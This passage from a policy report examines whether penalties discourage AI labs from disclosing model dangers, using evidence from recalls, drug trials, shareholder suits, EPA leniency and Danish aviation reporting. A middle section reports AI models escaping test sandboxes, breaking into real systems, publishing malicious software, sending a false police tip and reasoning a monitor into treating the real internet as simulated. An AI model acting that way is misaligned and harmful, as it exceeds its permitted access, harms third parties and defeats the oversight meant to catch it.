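In these economic models, a firm can avoid bad news by not testing, but outsiders can test an AI lab's released models. Plambeck and Taylor (2015) point out in *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards* that firms have an incentive to expose violations in their competitors' products, because regulators may then block the sale of those products. A lab that expects others to find a danger gains less by not testing for it, and loses the chance to fix it first. However, outsiders usually can't test a model that a lab uses only internally, so not testing is safest for the lab before release.

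Leaks and whistleblowers make hiding results riskier but don't necessarily lead to more disclosure. In the example above, the lab would skip testing rather than test in secret if the chance of a leak were above 92%. With a penalty of 60 instead of 20, that threshold falls to 31%. Whistleblowers therefore do more to encourage honest testing if they can also reveal that a lab chose not to test. Embedded evaluators might be able to reveal this too.

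Outsiders also can't verify labs' claims as easily as Grossman's buyers can count apples. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a position paper addressed to a leading AI conference, describes an "evidential inversion".

As the position paper observes, scientists in most machine learning research expect more openness when a claim matters more, but claims about the safety of frontier models are often the hardest to rerun. If outsiders can't check a reassuring report, the lab gains less from publishing it. In the example, reducing the value of a reassuring result from 5 to 1 would cut the gain from honest testing from 5.5 to 2.7, so a smaller penalty would be enough to stop that testing.

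AI labs differ from the firms in standard models of firm behavior mainly because a dangerous capability can also be good news for a lab. A model that can find serious flaws in widely used software is a threat, but it is also an impressive product. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) reports that when Anthropic warned in April 2026 that its Mythos model could do this, OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Labs may therefore publish alarming capability results more readily than the standard models predict. This doesn't apply to findings that a model deceives its users or that its safeguards are easy to get around, because those findings don't make the product more appealing.

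Impressive results also attract competitors. Ding models a lab that finds a danger and decides whether to warn the public, knowing that a rival may take the warning as a sign of progress and speed up its own research. Labs with a valuable lead have the most to lose if a rival speeds up, so they keep quiet more often. In Ding's numerical example, 18% of advanced labs that find a danger report it, compared with 28% of less advanced ones. The rival speeds up after 61% of warnings.

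This disadvantage comes from competition, since nobody in the model means to punish the lab, but retaliation would add to it. In Ding's model, as long as the rival doesn't respond to every warning, a penalty that took away half of what a lab gains by warning would halve the number of warnings. Ding also finds that a confidential channel to the people who can fix the problem would raise reporting to 31% among advanced labs and 33% among the others. These results depend on the assumption that a warning reveals progress only indirectly, but real labs often publish their models' scores at the same time.

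### What to look for after a penalty

If penalties discourage testing, labs would probably run fewer tests for dangers that could lead to a penalty. They might also run the same tests with less effort. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) explains that testers have to elicit a dangerous capability to assess it, and that the science of elicitation is still immature. A lab that gave its testers a few days and basic tools could truthfully report that they had found nothing. Someone checking for this effect would need to know which tests were run, how long testers worked and what tools they had.

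Labs might also keep testing but report the results more vaguely. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz found in *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (2018) that sellers who choose their own tests are likely to favor simple pass/fail ones. A lab could similarly announce that a model is below a danger threshold without saying how close it came, which gives critics less to quote. A lab with good results may even avoid starting a series of detailed reports, because stopping when the results got worse would be awkward. Dranove and Jin describe the same worry among sellers whose quality is high now but might fall.

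A lab may keep a report vague for security rather than from fear of a penalty, since details can help someone misuse a model. *The Singapore Consensus* notes that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. An outsider could help separate the two motives by comparing the full findings with the published version. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses limits on redaction, similar to ones Amodei has proposed, that would let a lab remove security-sensitive or commercially sensitive material but not findings that are merely unfavorable. If unfavorable findings made up a larger share of a lab's redactions after a penalty, security would be a poor explanation for the increase.

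Finally, the labs that still disclose bad news should mostly be those that outsiders already suspect have some. A lab whose model has just caused a public accident gains little from silence, while a lab with no such accident can stay silent and appear to have found nothing. The most forthcoming labs might then look the most dangerous, and published results might improve even though the models had not. In the simple model with evenly spread quality, raising the cost of disclosure from 0.1 to 0.3 increases the average quality of the firms that disclose from 0.6 to 0.8, only because firms with worse results stop publishing them.

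## Evidence from recalls, drug trials, pollution audits and accident reports

Investors, courts and governments have penalized candor in some industries and protected it in others, and researchers have measured how companies and their employees responded. Penalties reduced some kinds of disclosure, but companies often changed what they disclosed more than how much they disclosed. The effects also depended heavily on whether the penalty was for announcing bad news or for hiding it.

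### Product recalls

A company that finds a defect can recall the product early or wait until complaints or regulators pressure it to act. Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009) compared the two strategies in American consumer product recalls from 1996 to 2007. Their event study measured how far each company's share price moved around the recall announcement, after accounting for movements in the wider market. Share prices fell more after proactive recalls than after passive ones, regardless of the type of company or product. The researchers suggested that investors took an early recall as a sign that the defect was severe.

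If investors are right about that, the fall in price is a reaction to the defect and not a penalty for candor. Suppose proactive recalls eventually cost companies $50 million on average and passive ones $30 million. A $50 million fall in a company's value after a proactive recall would then be an accurate forecast. But a careful company that quickly recalled a product with a $30 million defect would also lose $50 million at first, because investors could not tell its recall from the others. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations with data on what each recall eventually cost. Under both, a manager deciding whether to announce a recall faces the same fall in price.

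*The Impact of Product Recall Announcements on Stock Market Reaction* examined 29 recalls by Chinese listed companies from 2002 to 2008 and found larger losses than in the United States. Related research in China found that passive recalls hurt share prices more than proactive ones, the opposite of the American result.

The American result may also be short-lived. Liu, Shankar and Yun (2017), in *Crisis Management Strategies and the Long-term Effects of Product Recalls on Firm Value*, studied 280 car recalls from 2005 to 2015 and tracked shareholders' returns over a longer period. MSI's summary of the results, *Long-term Effects of Product Recalls on Firm Value*, lists starting a recall voluntarily among the best choices for a company's long-term value. But managers may not be willing to wait for that reward. Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) note in their review of recall research that managers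 may hold back voluntary recalls for fear of looking incompetent and damaging their job prospects.

All of these samples include only recalls that took place and omit companies that found a defect but did not disclose it. The studies can therefore estimate how much companies lose by disclosing a defect, but not how many conceal one to avoid that loss.

### The Avandia trial register

The drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) posted its clinical trial results on a public website, which gave outsiders the data they needed to find a possible danger in Avandia, a diabetes drug that was one of its best-selling products. In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski combined 42 trials from the website, the published literature and the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in one analysis. They found 35 of the trials through GSK's website. Only five of the 42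 had been available to the FDA's advisers when they recommended approving the drug in 1999.

Patients who took rosiglitazone (Avandia) had 43% higher odds of a heart attack than those who did not, according to *Rosiglitazone and implications for pharmacovigilance* (Kazi, 2007). If 6 in 1,000 patients would have had a heart attack without the drug, 8 or 9 would have had one with it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 3% to 98%, so the data barely ruled out no effect. The estimated increase in deaths from heart disease was larger, at 64%, but could more easily have been due to chance.

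In *Cardiovascular safety of rosiglitazone*, a letter giving the company's side of the controversy, Krall (2007) wrote that GSK's own analyses in 2005 and 2006 had pointed in the same direction. Krall added that all such results depended heavily on the methods used and the trials included. The register therefore let outsiders independently reach and publicize a result that the company regarded as uncertain.

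Sales of Avandia fell by more than half over the next few years. In 2010 European regulators suspended the drug and the FDA restricted it. The FDA lifted most of its restrictions in 2013, after a re-examination of a large trial found no higher risk of heart attack than with standard treatments. GSK had lost most of the drug's sales over a danger that later evidence did not confirm. A competing drug whose maker had posted fewer trials would have been harder to analyze, and might have kept its sales.

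GSK nevertheless became more open. In 2013 it backed a campaign to publish the results of all clinical trials, and began letting outside researchers apply for data on individual patients. But this is weak evidence that companies stay candid after being penalized for it, because GSK was under legal pressure throughout. A 2004 court settlement in New York required it to post its results, so its register was not entirely voluntary (Medical Xpress, 2010). From 2007, Congress required companies to post the results of many trials. And in 2012 GSK pleaded guilty to charges that included failing to report some Avandia safety data to the FDA, so it had been hurt by concealing data as well as by disclosing it.

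### What companies disclose after a lawsuit

Shareholders often sue an American company when disappointing earnings bring down its share price, claiming that its managers misled them. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2008), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, followed the companies sued in 827 such cases filed between 1996 and 2005. After a lawsuit, companies became less likely to hold an earnings conference call or publish an earnings forecast. Those that still made forecasts looked less far ahead, gave figures less often, and used wider ranges when they did give figures.

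These companies' forecasts were about as accurate as before, so they probably said less by choice. Their results also surprised investors more than they used to. Rogers and Van Buskirk controlled for changes of chief executive and for trends affecting all companies, and concluded that lawsuits discourage disclosures that a company might later have to answer for.

Later researchers looked at good and bad news separately. They compared 630 companies that shareholders sued between 2001 and 2015, in 654 lawsuits, with similar companies that were not sued. Companies again made fewer forecasts in total after a lawsuit, but they cut back only on good or neutral news. They forecast bad news more often and earlier, and many companies that had never made forecasts began to do so. They also put out more press releases about bad news and said at least as much as before in conference calls.

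These lawsuits punish companies for failing to warn shareholders adequately about bad news. In 43% of the cases, shareholders complained that managers had given no warning, and in the other 57%, that the warning was too little or too late. A company can therefore reduce its risk by warning earlier and more clearly. A government that retaliates against a lab for warning about its models creates the opposite incentive, so the increase in disclosures of bad news after shareholder lawsuits is no reason to expect labs to warn more after retaliation.

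After a lawsuit, the companies also became more likely to beat analysts' expectations, so some of their additional forecasts of bad news may have been attempts to set an easy target rather than signs of greater candor. An AI lab might similarly exaggerate a danger before a release to make the test results look reassuring.

More than half of the lawsuits ended in dismissal, and the median settlement was $9.5 million, a small sum for many listed companies. However, even failed lawsuits lasted almost two years on average, took up managers' time and put their reputations at risk. Companies may therefore change what they disclose in response to an accusation, even if it never leads to a large payment.

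### Quiet climate goals

Companies also react when a competitor is sued. Robinson, Skinner and Wang (2023), in *Do Managers Factor Litigation Risk into Their Environmental Disclosure Decisions?*, studied American companies in the same industry as one sued over its environmental disclosures. They measured what share of these companies' environmental remarks in conference calls concerned the future, and compared it with the share at companies in similar industries.

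That share rose after the lawsuit, and the onlookers talked about more distant dates. They also became more likely to publish targets for future emissions and less likely to publish their past emissions. Outsiders can try to check a figure for last year's emissions, but they can't yet show that a company has missed a target for 2050. The onlookers that already faced the highest risk of a lawsuit changed the most. There was also some evidence that onlookers responded more when the lawsuit attracted a lot of news coverage, which suggests that managers were reacting to the case.

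The result rests on only seven lawsuits, so one unusual industry could have strongly affected it. Robinson and colleagues therefore repeated the test in a broader sample, using a general measure of each company's lawsuit risk, and got a similar result. Investor interest might explain why companies started talking more about the future, but it would not easily explain why they published less about their past emissions.

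Some companies have also stopped publicizing their targets. In 2022 the climate consultancy South Pole surveyed more than 1,200 large companies and found that about a quarter did not intend to publicize their climate targets more than they had to. One of several reasons was the fear that activists would accuse them of exaggerating. Political retaliation became a more serious threat later. Most of the big American banks that left their climate alliance during that later period kept their own targets.

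Surveys don't show whether a company that has gone quiet about its climate target is still working toward it. Outsiders would need to compare the emissions of quiet companies with those of companies that still advertise their goals, but the quiet companies may also disclose less about their emissions. In this report's earlier example of a cheap restriction, the company stopped talking about the restriction but kept it. Research on climate disclosure supports the prediction that companies will go quiet much better than the prediction that they will keep their commitments.

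### A safe harbor for forecasts

A safe harbor is a rule that shields a firm from liability if it discloses or acts in a specified way. Congress created one for company forecasts in 1995. It protects a company from some shareholder lawsuits over a forecast that proves wrong, for example if the forecast came with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong.

Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information*, examined 523 computer hardware, software and drug companies before and after the law. Afterward, more of them published earnings and sales forecasts, and the average number of forecasts rose. The increase was largest among the companies most at risk of a lawsuit, as one would expect if the law had caused it, though the late 1990s were unusual years for technology companies, which might have talked more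 about the future anyway. The forecasts did not become less accurate, so the companies did not appear to be using the law's protection to mislead investors.

Managers were slow to trust the new protection. In an early review, staff at the US securities regulator, the SEC, reported that companies still seemed reluctant to publish significantly more about the future. Courts had not yet settled what the law meant, so companies could not know how well it would protect them.

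Other changes in the law have had conflicting effects. In 1999 a federal appeals court made it harder for shareholders in western states to sue. A study described by the American Accounting Association compared 467 companies there with the same number of similar companies elsewhere, from four years before the decision to four years after. The newly protected companies issued fewer forecasts, then issued more when a later legal change made it easier to sue. They had apparently been using forecasts to deter lawsuits, and had less reason to do so once lawsuits became less likely.

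Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018), in *Shareholder litigation and corporate disclosure*, found the opposite. After states made it harder for shareholders to sue managers on the company's behalf, companies made more forecasts, filed more voluntary reports and discussed their results at greater length. The states changed their laws in different years, so a national trend is an unlikely explanation.

The threat of a lawsuit can therefore lead a company to disclose less or more, depending on whether its managers are more afraid of saying something wrong or of failing to warn. General protection from lawsuits reduces both fears, so its effect on disclosure is hard to predict. Protection that covers only companies that disclose should increase disclosure more reliably, because staying silent remains as risky as before.

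Safe harbors can also lead companies to publish warnings that contain little information. Nelson and Pritchard (2007), in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, found that companies added cautionary language when the risk of lawsuits rose but did not remove it when the risk fell. If warnings accumulate like this, readers may struggle to tell which ones reflect a new danger.

### Lower fines for companies that report themselves

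Since 1995 the EPA's Audit Policy has reduced or waived fines for companies that report their own violations. To qualify, a company must find the violation through its own monitoring, report it within 21 days and usually correct it within 60. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that cause serious harm. Nearly 3,500 facilities used it between 1997 and 2003.

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) asked whether the facilities that reported themselves then behaved better. They matched 688 of these facilities with others in the same industry that had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in the previous two years. The full sample had 19,986 facilities. They measured environmental performance by counting abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured tank.

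| Facilities that reported a violation | Change in abnormal releases | Change in inspections |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20% fewer | 17% fewer |
| No violations or enforcement actions in recent years | 23% fewer | 23% fewer |
| At least one in recent years | 7% fewer, which could easily be chance | No detectable change |

The facilities had averaged 1.7 abnormal releases a year, so a typical facility had about one fewer every three years. Inspectors also visited less often, although the EPA had never promised fewer inspections. In the published version of the research, Toffel and Short (2011) concluded that the facilities' later conduct justified the less frequent inspections.

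These figures are partial evidence against the objection that a shield protects wrongdoers. Facilities with a record of violations did not clearly improve after reporting themselves, but inspectors did not scrutinize them any less. The difference in improvement between these facilities and those with clean records was only borderline significant, so the policy may have helped past violators somewhat more, or facilities with clean records somewhat less, than the table suggests.

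Toffel and Short matched facilities on past records, but the EPA had not assigned facilities to the policy at random, so they could not separate the effect of self-reporting from the effect of having the kind of manager who chooses it. A manager who sets up an audit program might also replace old tanks, even without a discount on fines.

Companies may also have reported mainly minor violations. Other researchers compared self-reported violations with those that inspectors found and concluded that the typical self-reported one was relatively minor, often a failure to file a report. A company has little reason to report a serious violation unless it is sure it will qualify for leniency. Reports of minor violations can still be useful if the audits behind them prevent accidents, but a regulator should not assume that they cover the worst problems.

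Leniency probably worked better because the EPA was still inspecting. Short and Toffel had earlier found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently given them more attention. But a former EPA lawyer said the agency tended to treat a confession as a "red flag", so facilities had to weigh a smaller fine against the chance of attracting suspicion.

### Accident reports in Denmark

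Danish aviation provides evidence on the effects of penalizing candor. Pilots used to report safety problems without legal protection. In 1997 the country's freedom of information law forced the aviation authority to disclose these reports. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by an official at the authority. Airlines complained, and accident investigators stopped sharing additional information with the authority.

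People were also afraid of punishment. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains that air traffic controllers hid occasions when aircraft came too close together, particularly if the controllers were partly to blame. In 2001 the Danish parliament unanimously passed a law to address both fears. A pilot, controller or mechanic who reports an incident within 72 hours cannot be punished for it, and anyone who reveals the reporter's identity commits an offense. The immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or drug and alcohol abuse. An employer can still retrain someone or take them off duty, but not as a punishment.

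Reports of problems during flight rose by more than 75%, according to ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented to the United Nations aviation agency. Reports of all kinds totaled 3,617 in 2002. About a quarter came from air traffic control and covered incidents that had previously gone unreported.

The law made reporting compulsory while also making reports confidential and protecting the people who filed them, so the increase does not show how much protection alone achieved. The earlier fall is better evidence about publicity, because the authority had not yet introduced the other changes. The fall and the later rise may also have been similar in size. If flight reports had halved by 1998 and stayed at that level until 2001, a 75% rise would have brought them back to about 88% of their 1996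 number. Much of the new law's apparent success may have come from reversing the fall that publicity had caused.

The best evidence that reporting made flying safer, and did not just produce more reports, concerns runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it should not be. Early reports revealed the problem, and in autumn 2002 the authority began a campaign against it. In Christensen's figures for private aviation, reported incursions rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell steadily to 9 in 2006. The rise in 2003 may have occurred because pilots had learned to recognize and report incursions, not because they were causing more. The later fall could also reflect less reporting of incursions, but the total number of reports of all kinds still averaged about 3,700 a year, so pilots had not generally lost interest in the system.

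These numbers are small, and most of the problem was at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. A single change there could have produced much of the improvement. The reports still helped the authority see where to look.

Denmark introduced a similar system for hospitals in 2004, with less encouraging results. Researchers studying how hospital staff learned from incidents found shortcomings in how lessons reached staff, and signs that hospitals still focused on the person involved. Protecting people from punishment can produce many reports, but someone then has to analyze them and change the equipment, training or rules.

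### Which findings apply to AI labs

The research on companies that watched a competitor face an environmental lawsuit probably applies best to AI labs, because any company that fears an accusation has the choice it describes. A lab can replace a statement that outsiders could check now with a goal they can't check for years. If labs react the same way as those companies, they will publish less about how their current models behaved in tests and more about the safety methods they plan to develop. Researchers could measure this by counting the two kinds of statement in successive reports. But with only about six leading labs, a change of communications staff at one company could look like an industry trend.

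The evidence from recalls applies less well, because a recall is always bad news for the manufacturer, while a dangerous capability can also be good news for a lab. A closer comparison would be a lab withdrawing a model because the model had deceived customers or its safeguards had failed.

Shareholder lawsuits matter more to labs that sell shares to the public, as Anthropic now does. The safe harbor for forecasts would protect them only partly, because it excludes statements made in an initial public offering and statements about present facts. A lab could therefore have some protection for predicting what its next model will do, but not for reporting how an existing model performed in a test. This difference might reinforce the shift toward talking about the future.

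The EPA could offer leniency because it controlled the fines and could inspect companies that did not report themselves. No legal standard covers most of what a lab promises, so a lab that discloses a problem may not have broken any rule and may have no fine to reduce. The agency that receives the report may also be unable to stop another agency from punishing the lab. Toffel and Short needed hundreds of similar facilities to detect a 20% improvement, which would be undetectable among half a dozen labs.

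The Danish system protected individuals by hiding their names among thousands of reports, and the authority could publish an anonymous summary every year. An anonymous report about a frontier model would often identify its developer, because only one lab may have a model with the capability it describes. To protect labs, the system would therefore have to keep the contents of reports confidential as well as the names, so the public would learn less.

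The comparison with aviation is much closer inside a lab. A large lab has thousands of employees, and an engineer who misconfigured a test has the same reason to keep quiet as a controller who let two aircraft get too close together. The lab doesn't need a new law to promise that it won't punish people who report their own mistakes. Such a promise would help it learn more about its failures, but its executives would still have to decide whether to tell anyone else.

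## Do labs still raise concerns in public?

Since the government punished Anthropic in February 2026, AI labs have disclosed serious failures of their own models, and their leaders have continued to warn about the dangers of more advanced AI. If labs have become more cautious, it is mainly in what they say about the government. The most direct evidence of fear comes from briefs that AI employees and trade associations filed in Anthropic's lawsuits.

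### What the court briefs show

*Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reported on March 10 that more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Employees of the two companies filed again in the Washington appeals court in April, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Google employees support Anthropic's AI 'red lines'*. The August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes a further brief, in which 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's measures threatened to "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand the technology.

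The employees who signed the briefs spoke out publicly, which they said others would be afraid to do. Frightened employees would not have signed, so the signatures don't refute this argument, but the briefs also can't show how many people have stopped speaking out. Lawyers also write briefs to persuade, and Anthropic had a stronger case if the government's measures discouraged speech.

Judge Rita Lin's legal test was whether the measures would "chill a person of ordinary firmness", which did not require evidence that anyone had stopped speaking. The government did not dispute that the measures would have this effect. She wrote in a heading that they "have chilled speech", but in the text below it she described only a risk and gave no example of a person or company that withheld a warning.

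Four trade associations made a more commercial argument in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). They predicted that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether selling to the government was worth the risk. Much of the brief is about the burden of removing Claude from products. Contractors can't always tell which lines of code Claude helped write, and some expected a replacement to take at least six months. The section on members' freedom of speech takes up less than two of the brief's 35 pages and gives no example of a company that kept quiet.

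The reaction the associations predicted also differs from silence, because a company that stops selling to the government has less to lose by criticizing it and might speak more freely. Companies that keep selling to the government can let an association speak for them, as these companies did, without standing out individually.

Hegseth said on February 24 that the Pentagon's other vendors had "never raised" Anthropic's concerns. His remark is poor evidence of a chilling effect because he made it three days before the ban. The other vendors may have had no objections, or may have kept quiet to win contracts. Hegseth was also negotiating with Anthropic, so he had a reason to make it feel isolated. OpenAI said publicly within days that it shared Anthropic's objections, but it was announcing its own Pentagon contract at the time, so it was not taking the same risk.

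### Labs' reports of their own failures

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One of the models, Mythos 5, published malicious software that 15 real systems installed.

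Anthropic disclosed the break-ins on July 30, a week after starting its search. It might have been able to keep them secret, since the two organizations it had managed to reach had not noticed them. But the partner that built the tests also knew, and OpenAI's announcement had given journalists an obvious reason to ask every other lab about similar incidents. A lab that discloses second can also share the blame with the first. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) covered the two companies' disclosures together, as a sign of a wider problem with how labs secure their tests.

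Anthropic also judged itself rather leniently in the July report. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and listed ways they differed from OpenAI's. In September it withdrew that judgment because it now thought its models had dismissed strong evidence that they were on the real internet and had behaved recklessly. It had also found a fourth break-in, and had searched about 481 million transcripts without finding any others as serious.

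The September report contains several admissions that an opponent could quote:

- Anthropic's tests before release had not warned it that misalignment this severe was present.
- In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models still took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.
- One kind of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the internet was simulated.

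Labs have a strong reason to hide findings like these, because a model that misjudges its situation is a less attractive product. The report is therefore good evidence that retaliation has not stopped Anthropic from disclosing technical risks. It is weaker evidence about other labs, since Anthropic had already shown that it would accept a large penalty. Outside scrutiny may also have helped, since Anthropic found the transcripts that led it to the fourth incident while preparing material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems.

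Some incidents reached the public in other ways. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. In the fall, news organizations reported that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website and that an Anthropic model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The news reports do not show whether the labs would have disclosed those incidents unprompted.

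Comparing the number of disclosures before and after February would therefore be misleading. Labs disclosed more failures in 2026 partly because their models caused more of them. If a lab disclosed three of its four incidents one year and six of twelve the next, its disclosures would double, but the share of incidents it disclosed would fall from 75% to 50%. Outsiders can't calculate that share because they don't know the total number of incidents.

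### Warnings about AI and criticism of the government

Labs' leaders spoke more boldly about technical risk toward the end of the year. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the main methods of checking models' alignment would get worse as models improved. He proposed that labs agree not to pass certain limits until they can monitor AI better (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

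On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing his company's own figures on how well its models predict text. Kaplan warned that a limit on perplexity alone, a measure of text prediction, would push labs toward reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. He noted that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, predict text about equally well but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

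Labs have been more guarded about the government. These are prominent examples since February, not a complete record:

| | Warnings about the technology | Criticism of the government |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reported four break-ins by its models and called for a coordinated slowdown | Sued over its exclusion and asked for a rehearing |
| OpenAI | Reported the Hugging Face break-in and proposed common limits | Shared Anthropic's objections but signed a Pentagon contract |
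| Google | Signed a joint letter about AI-enabled cyberattacks | Some employees backed Anthropic in court |

OpenAI and Google employees spoke for themselves, not for their employers. Anthropic's criticism is also a special case, because a company that sues the government has to argue that the government acted illegally. A better test would be whether Anthropic criticizes officials over matters unrelated to the lawsuit.

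Technical warnings are less likely to provoke retaliation, because they mostly describe the labs' own failures. The November proposals also partly suit the administration, because Trump has encouraged labs to police themselves and The Rupture Brief notes that Altman and Brockman's essay names no government overseer. Anthropic went further that month, when Amodei proposed a federal law. Fear of retaliation could explain why OpenAI did not, but so could a long-standing preference for fewer rules. The two companies disagreed about regulation before February.

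Executives have also learned that private criticism can become evidence. On the day of the ban, Amodei sent employees a memo calling OpenAI's agreed safeguards "safety theater" and accusing OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying. The Information published it on March 4. Less than two weeks later, a Pentagon official cited the article in a court declaration, although the leak came too late to have influenced the formal designation. An executive at another lab might decide it is safer not to write such criticism down, and nobody outside the lab could see that chilling effect.

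### A lawsuit that quotes the labs' warnings

Private plaintiffs, as well as the government, could penalize labs for candor. On November 12 the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices, and argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computer systems. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported the next day that no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had responded.

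Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses AI companies' own statements as evidence that the companies knew of the danger. It quotes Altman's prediction in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". It also cites a version of Anthropic's prospectus, filed two days before the complaint, in which Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophe could be too costly for the whole insurance industry to cover.

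The plaintiffs agree with the companies' warnings ("Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong") and want the companies to act on them, so the lawsuit is not retaliation for speaking out. They also sued Meta, although the complaint quotes a much milder warning from its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He said that superhuman AI raises "many important concerns", including misuse and the need to keep humanity in control. A lab therefore could not have counted on avoiding the lawsuit by speaking more mildly. If the plaintiffs won, the order would bind all five companies, so none would fall behind the other four for having been frank.

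The lawsuit could still make labs less candid. Suppose a lab expects to be sued whatever it says, but its warnings raise the plaintiffs' chance of winning from 2% to 4%. If losing the suit would cost the lab 1,000, in the units of the earlier examples, the warnings add 20 to its expected loss. A 20% chance of losing 100 to retaliation adds the same amount, which was enough to make a commitment unprofitable in the first of those examples. In both cases, a lab's lawyers might advise it to say less.

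Labs would have less legal protection against lawsuits that use their public statements as evidence than against government punishment for those statements. The First Amendment limits how the government can punish a company for its speech, but it generally doesn't stop a plaintiff from quoting that speech in court. But a court has to hear both sides before it can rule for the plaintiff, whereas Trump and Hegseth announced Anthropic's punishment before anyone had written the formal justification.

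Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, also gain little by going quiet now, because neither can take back what he has already said. Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014. A new admission about a current model could do more damage, because it would show what the company knew when it released the model. Labs may therefore keep warning in general terms about the future while publishing fewer details of present failures, much as companies did after a competitor faced an environmental lawsuit.

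OpenAI's proposals and Anthropic's reply came within about three weeks of the lawsuit, so the lawsuit did not silence the labs' leaders. But the proposals mostly concern future models, on which a lawsuit has the least effect. Incident reports published in 2027 will be a better test of whether labs still raise concerns in public.

### The charge that labs warn out of self-interest

Critics say labs exaggerate dangers to win rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation in its own favor. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the California safety law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

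That exemption protects startups, but a law can still favor the largest labs over medium-sized ones. If complying cost $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company just above the threshold but only 0.02% for one earning $50 billion.

Public Citizen makes a nearly opposite accusation. In a letter in August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies said there was a "limited window" to prepare for widespread AI-enabled cyberattacks and called for more government investment in protecting hospitals, water systems and other infrastructure. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter* accuses the companies of fighting the safeguards that would reduce the danger. Both accusations could be true, since a company can oppose strict rules and support ones that hurt its rivals more. But the signatories' records differ, and Anthropic has supported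 some regulation that other labs opposed.

A warning can also serve as advertising. When Anthropic reported its July incidents, Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* was subtitled "Real worry or marketing?" Marketing is a more plausible motive for claiming that a model is extremely good at hacking than for reporting the July incidents, in which Claude mostly used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. It is even less plausible for the September report, in which Anthropic admitted that its models had reasoned badly and its tests had missed the problem.

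Self-interest can affect the details of a proposal even when the concern behind it is sincere. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic's models divide text into smaller pieces than OpenAI's, which makes each piece easier to predict. A simple limit on perplexity per piece would therefore make Anthropic look closer to the limit than OpenAI. Each company took a position that suited it, although Kaplan's objections are reasonable on technical grounds and Pachocki had proposed combining perplexity with other measurements, which could correct for the difference in piece size.

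A warning can be both self-serving and true, which is the best reply to the charge. Outsiders can judge it by whether independent evidence supports it and whether the lab itself makes a sacrifice. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost", although they gave no figure. The lawsuit will also put pressure on labs that exaggerate. A company that tells the court its leaders' warnings were overblown will confirm the suspicion that the warnings were marketing, while one that stands by them will help the plaintiffs.

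Suspecting a lab of advertising when it publishes bad news is itself a small penalty. A lab accused of this gains less trust than it expected, so it has less reason to publish bad news again.

### How to detect silence

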